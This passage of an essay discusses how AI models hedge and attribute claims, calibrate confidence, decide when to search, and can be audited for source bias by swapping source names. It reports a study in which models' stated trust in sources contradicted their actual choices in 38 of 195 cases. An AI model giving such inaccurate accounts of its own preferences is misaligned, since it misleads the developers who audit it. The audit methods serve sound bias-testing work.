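| "claims" | "Said", next to the agency's higher figure | Readers see the reason for doubt instead of a hint of it |
| "allegedly falsified" | "Alleged" stays, with the charge and the denial | The case is still open |
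| "allegedly took bribes" | The conviction replaces the adverb | A court has decided |
| No mention of what is in dispute | The company disputes the amount, not the leak | "Claims" could suggest that the company denies everything |

There seems to be no published trial of these recommendations on assistants. The first four follow newsroom rules, such as the Associated Press's requirement to name the source in the same sentence and Reuters's preference for "said". The experiments on crime stories support describing the evidence, because those descriptions seemed to affect readers' own judgement of guilt more than hedges like "allegedly" did.

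An assistant that uses "said" should still give any good reason for doubt. If the company's first estimates of two earlier leaks were far too low, the assistant should add that instead of using "claimed". When a sentence contains several claims, it can be hard to tell which part is disputed. Claim-splitting software such as *CREDENCE* could help.

An assistant that doesn't know the source of a report shouldn't supply one. Requiring a named source for every report would push a model towards inventing an agency and a date, which is worse than writing "reportedly". The assistant can instead write "I can't identify who first reported this", which is honest and more informative than "reportedly".

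### What the changes cost

The second version of the paragraph has 89 words and the first has 39. Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone can raise readers' confidence, so the extra detail could offset some of its benefit. An assistant can limit this by giving the full attribution only for facts that matter to the question. For example, it can leave out the bribes when someone asks whether the river is safe to swim in.

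The German experiment with "allegedly" and strangers' faces suggests that readers also skip hedges, and they seem likely to skip more if every sentence has one. Yona and colleagues argue that a model that hedges everything equally gives no signal about any single answer. They suggest flagging only the doubtful part, such as one date or one line of code. They also acknowledge the commercial worry that users prefer decisive answers and may mistake hedges for incompetence.

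Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that gives a number instead of a hedge. The numbers matched the model's confidence slightly better than the hedges did, at 0.81 against 0.78 on PopQA. But a number can look more precise than it is. If 14 of 20 repeated answers agree, the estimate is 70 percent, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The estimate also measures how consistently the model answers, but most readers will take "70 percent" as the chance that the answer is true. "About two in three, going by how consistently I answer this" would be more accurate, though few people would want to read it often.

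Matching hedges to confidence also removes some useful caution. An assistant that is confidently wrong about a drug interaction may still hedge out of habit, which helps the user. After Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, it would drop that hedge. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop a model from being confidently wrong. Developers would therefore have to test whether the trained model still gives separate safety advice, such as "Check this with a pharmacist".

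### Should the assistant search instead?

Often it should. "The last train may leave at 23:10" is a poor answer from an assistant that could look at the timetable. Let q be the chance that its answer is wrong, s the chance that a search would correct it, L the harm of a wrong answer and k the cost of searching. A search is worthwhile if

q × s × L > k

Suppose the assistant is 95 percent sure of a train's departure time, a search would correct four errors in five, and missing the train would delay the user by an hour. Searching would save the user an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60, or 2.4 minutes, and would take only a few seconds. So the assistant should search even though it is fairly sure.

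Yona and colleagues argue that search tools make a model's awareness of its own uncertainty more important, because the model needs it to decide when to search and how far to trust the results. Without it, models search for information they already have or fail to search when they should. This is a good argument, but low confidence can't be the only trigger for a search. ChatGPT flatly denied that the American raid on Caracas had happened, and if it was as confident as its wording suggested, such a trigger wouldn't have made it search. An assistant should also search whenever the answer could have changed since its training data ended, however confident it is.

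Searching removes only the doubt that exists because the assistant hasn't looked. If investigators haven't found the cause of a fire, a search will confirm that nobody knows it, and "may" is still the right word. Search results can also contradict each other. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, with nothing to show which was right. Even when "Can't be answered" was an option, most of the models usually picked one of the tables. The three OLMo 2 models gave "Can't be answered" a probability of 1 percent or less, while Qwen 2.5 32B gave it 59 percent.

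These models are at least a generation old, but the result shows why an assistant shouldn't automatically replace a hedge with a plain statement after a search. It can instead say specifically what remains uncertain: "Two newspapers reported the resignation this morning, both citing the same unnamed official, and the ministry hasn't commented."

### Auditing an assistant by swapping sources

Developers could turn the proposed test with a government's casualty figure and hospital records into a routine audit, in which only the source changes while the evidence stays the same. Schuster and colleagues swapped sources in this way to study models' choices between conflicting facts. They measured how likely a model was to choose fact A with no sources, added sources to both facts, and measured again:

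source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

If a model chooses A 55 percent of the time without sources and 75 percent when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency over the user is 20 points. Subtracting the 55 percent removes any preference for A itself. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour options in a particular position.

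Choices aren't wording, so an audit of hedges and attribution verbs has to look at what the assistant writes. It could work like this:

1. Write a few hundred short files about invented events. Each contains one statement and some independent records, which confirm it, contradict it or don't settle it.
2. Copy each file several times and change only who made the statement, for example the governments of two invented countries, a newspaper and a private individual. Give all of them the same record of accuracy. Include one copy with no source.
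3. Ask the assistant for an ordinary summary of each copy, with the documents in different orders.
4. Hide the sources' names, and have people or a well-tested judge model record the attribution verb, any hedge, whether the attribution survived and whether the summary vouches for the statement.
5. Compare the copies of each file, and then compare files with different records.

The last comparison matters because an assistant that always wrote "said" and ignored the records would still pass the swap test. The copy without a source shows how much the assistant believes the statement from the records alone, but it can't serve as a baseline for "claimed" because there is nobody to attribute the statement to.

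Here is how the results might look (the figures are invented):

| Summaries with "claimed", "reportedly" or "allegedly" | Records confirm the statement | Records don't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Government A | 3% | 10% |
| Government B | 5% | 35% |

The assistant responds to the evidence in both cases, but when the records don't settle the matter, it casts doubt on Government B far more often. Only the name differs, so the 25-point gap comes from the source's identity. If the summaries were independent, the developer would need about 200 files per government to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a smaller gap, such as 10 versus 20 percent. Using the same files for both usually reduces that number.

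Using invented names in a test removes the effect of a source's reputation, but users ask about real sources. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) paired models with real sources, mostly websites such as shops and booking services, and found a clear preference for or against the source in 110 of 144 pairs. All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar shop. An audit that tests one newspaper and one ministry therefore can't show how a model treats other sources. If a gap appears with real names but not with invented ones, the developer has to check whether the source's record justifies it.

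The results also need to be separated by topic, because an average can hide large differences. Germani and Spitale found that attributing a text to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by about 6 points across all their topics, but by about 24 points on international relations. On the war in Gaza, it raised agreement by about 1 point.

How strongly the text presents its source may also matter. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) keeps a wrong answer fixed and changes the wording around it, from no note, to "one source suggests", to "according to the verified source". A developer could use the same wordings to test whether an assistant drops its hedges because a document is labeled verified.

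Asking the assistant which sources it trusts does not replace any of this. Schuster and colleagues did this for 15 pairs of source types in 13 models, and in 38 of the 195 cases the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it had shown when choosing between facts. Telling the assistant to be fair may not work either. When Khan and colleagues instructed models to avoid bias in choosing news stories, the preferences barely changed and sometimes grew stronger. Schuster and colleagues had more success with extra training, which reduced models' tendency to believe the documents' most repeated claim by up to 79 percent. After trying either kind of fix, a developer should run the audit again on new files.

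Users can run a rough version of this comparison themselves. A press release on Germani and Spitale's study, published by the German science news service idw, recommends asking the same question twice, once with the source and once without. Assistants vary their wording even when the prompt stays the same, so a single changed word could be chance, and it's worth repeating each version a few times.
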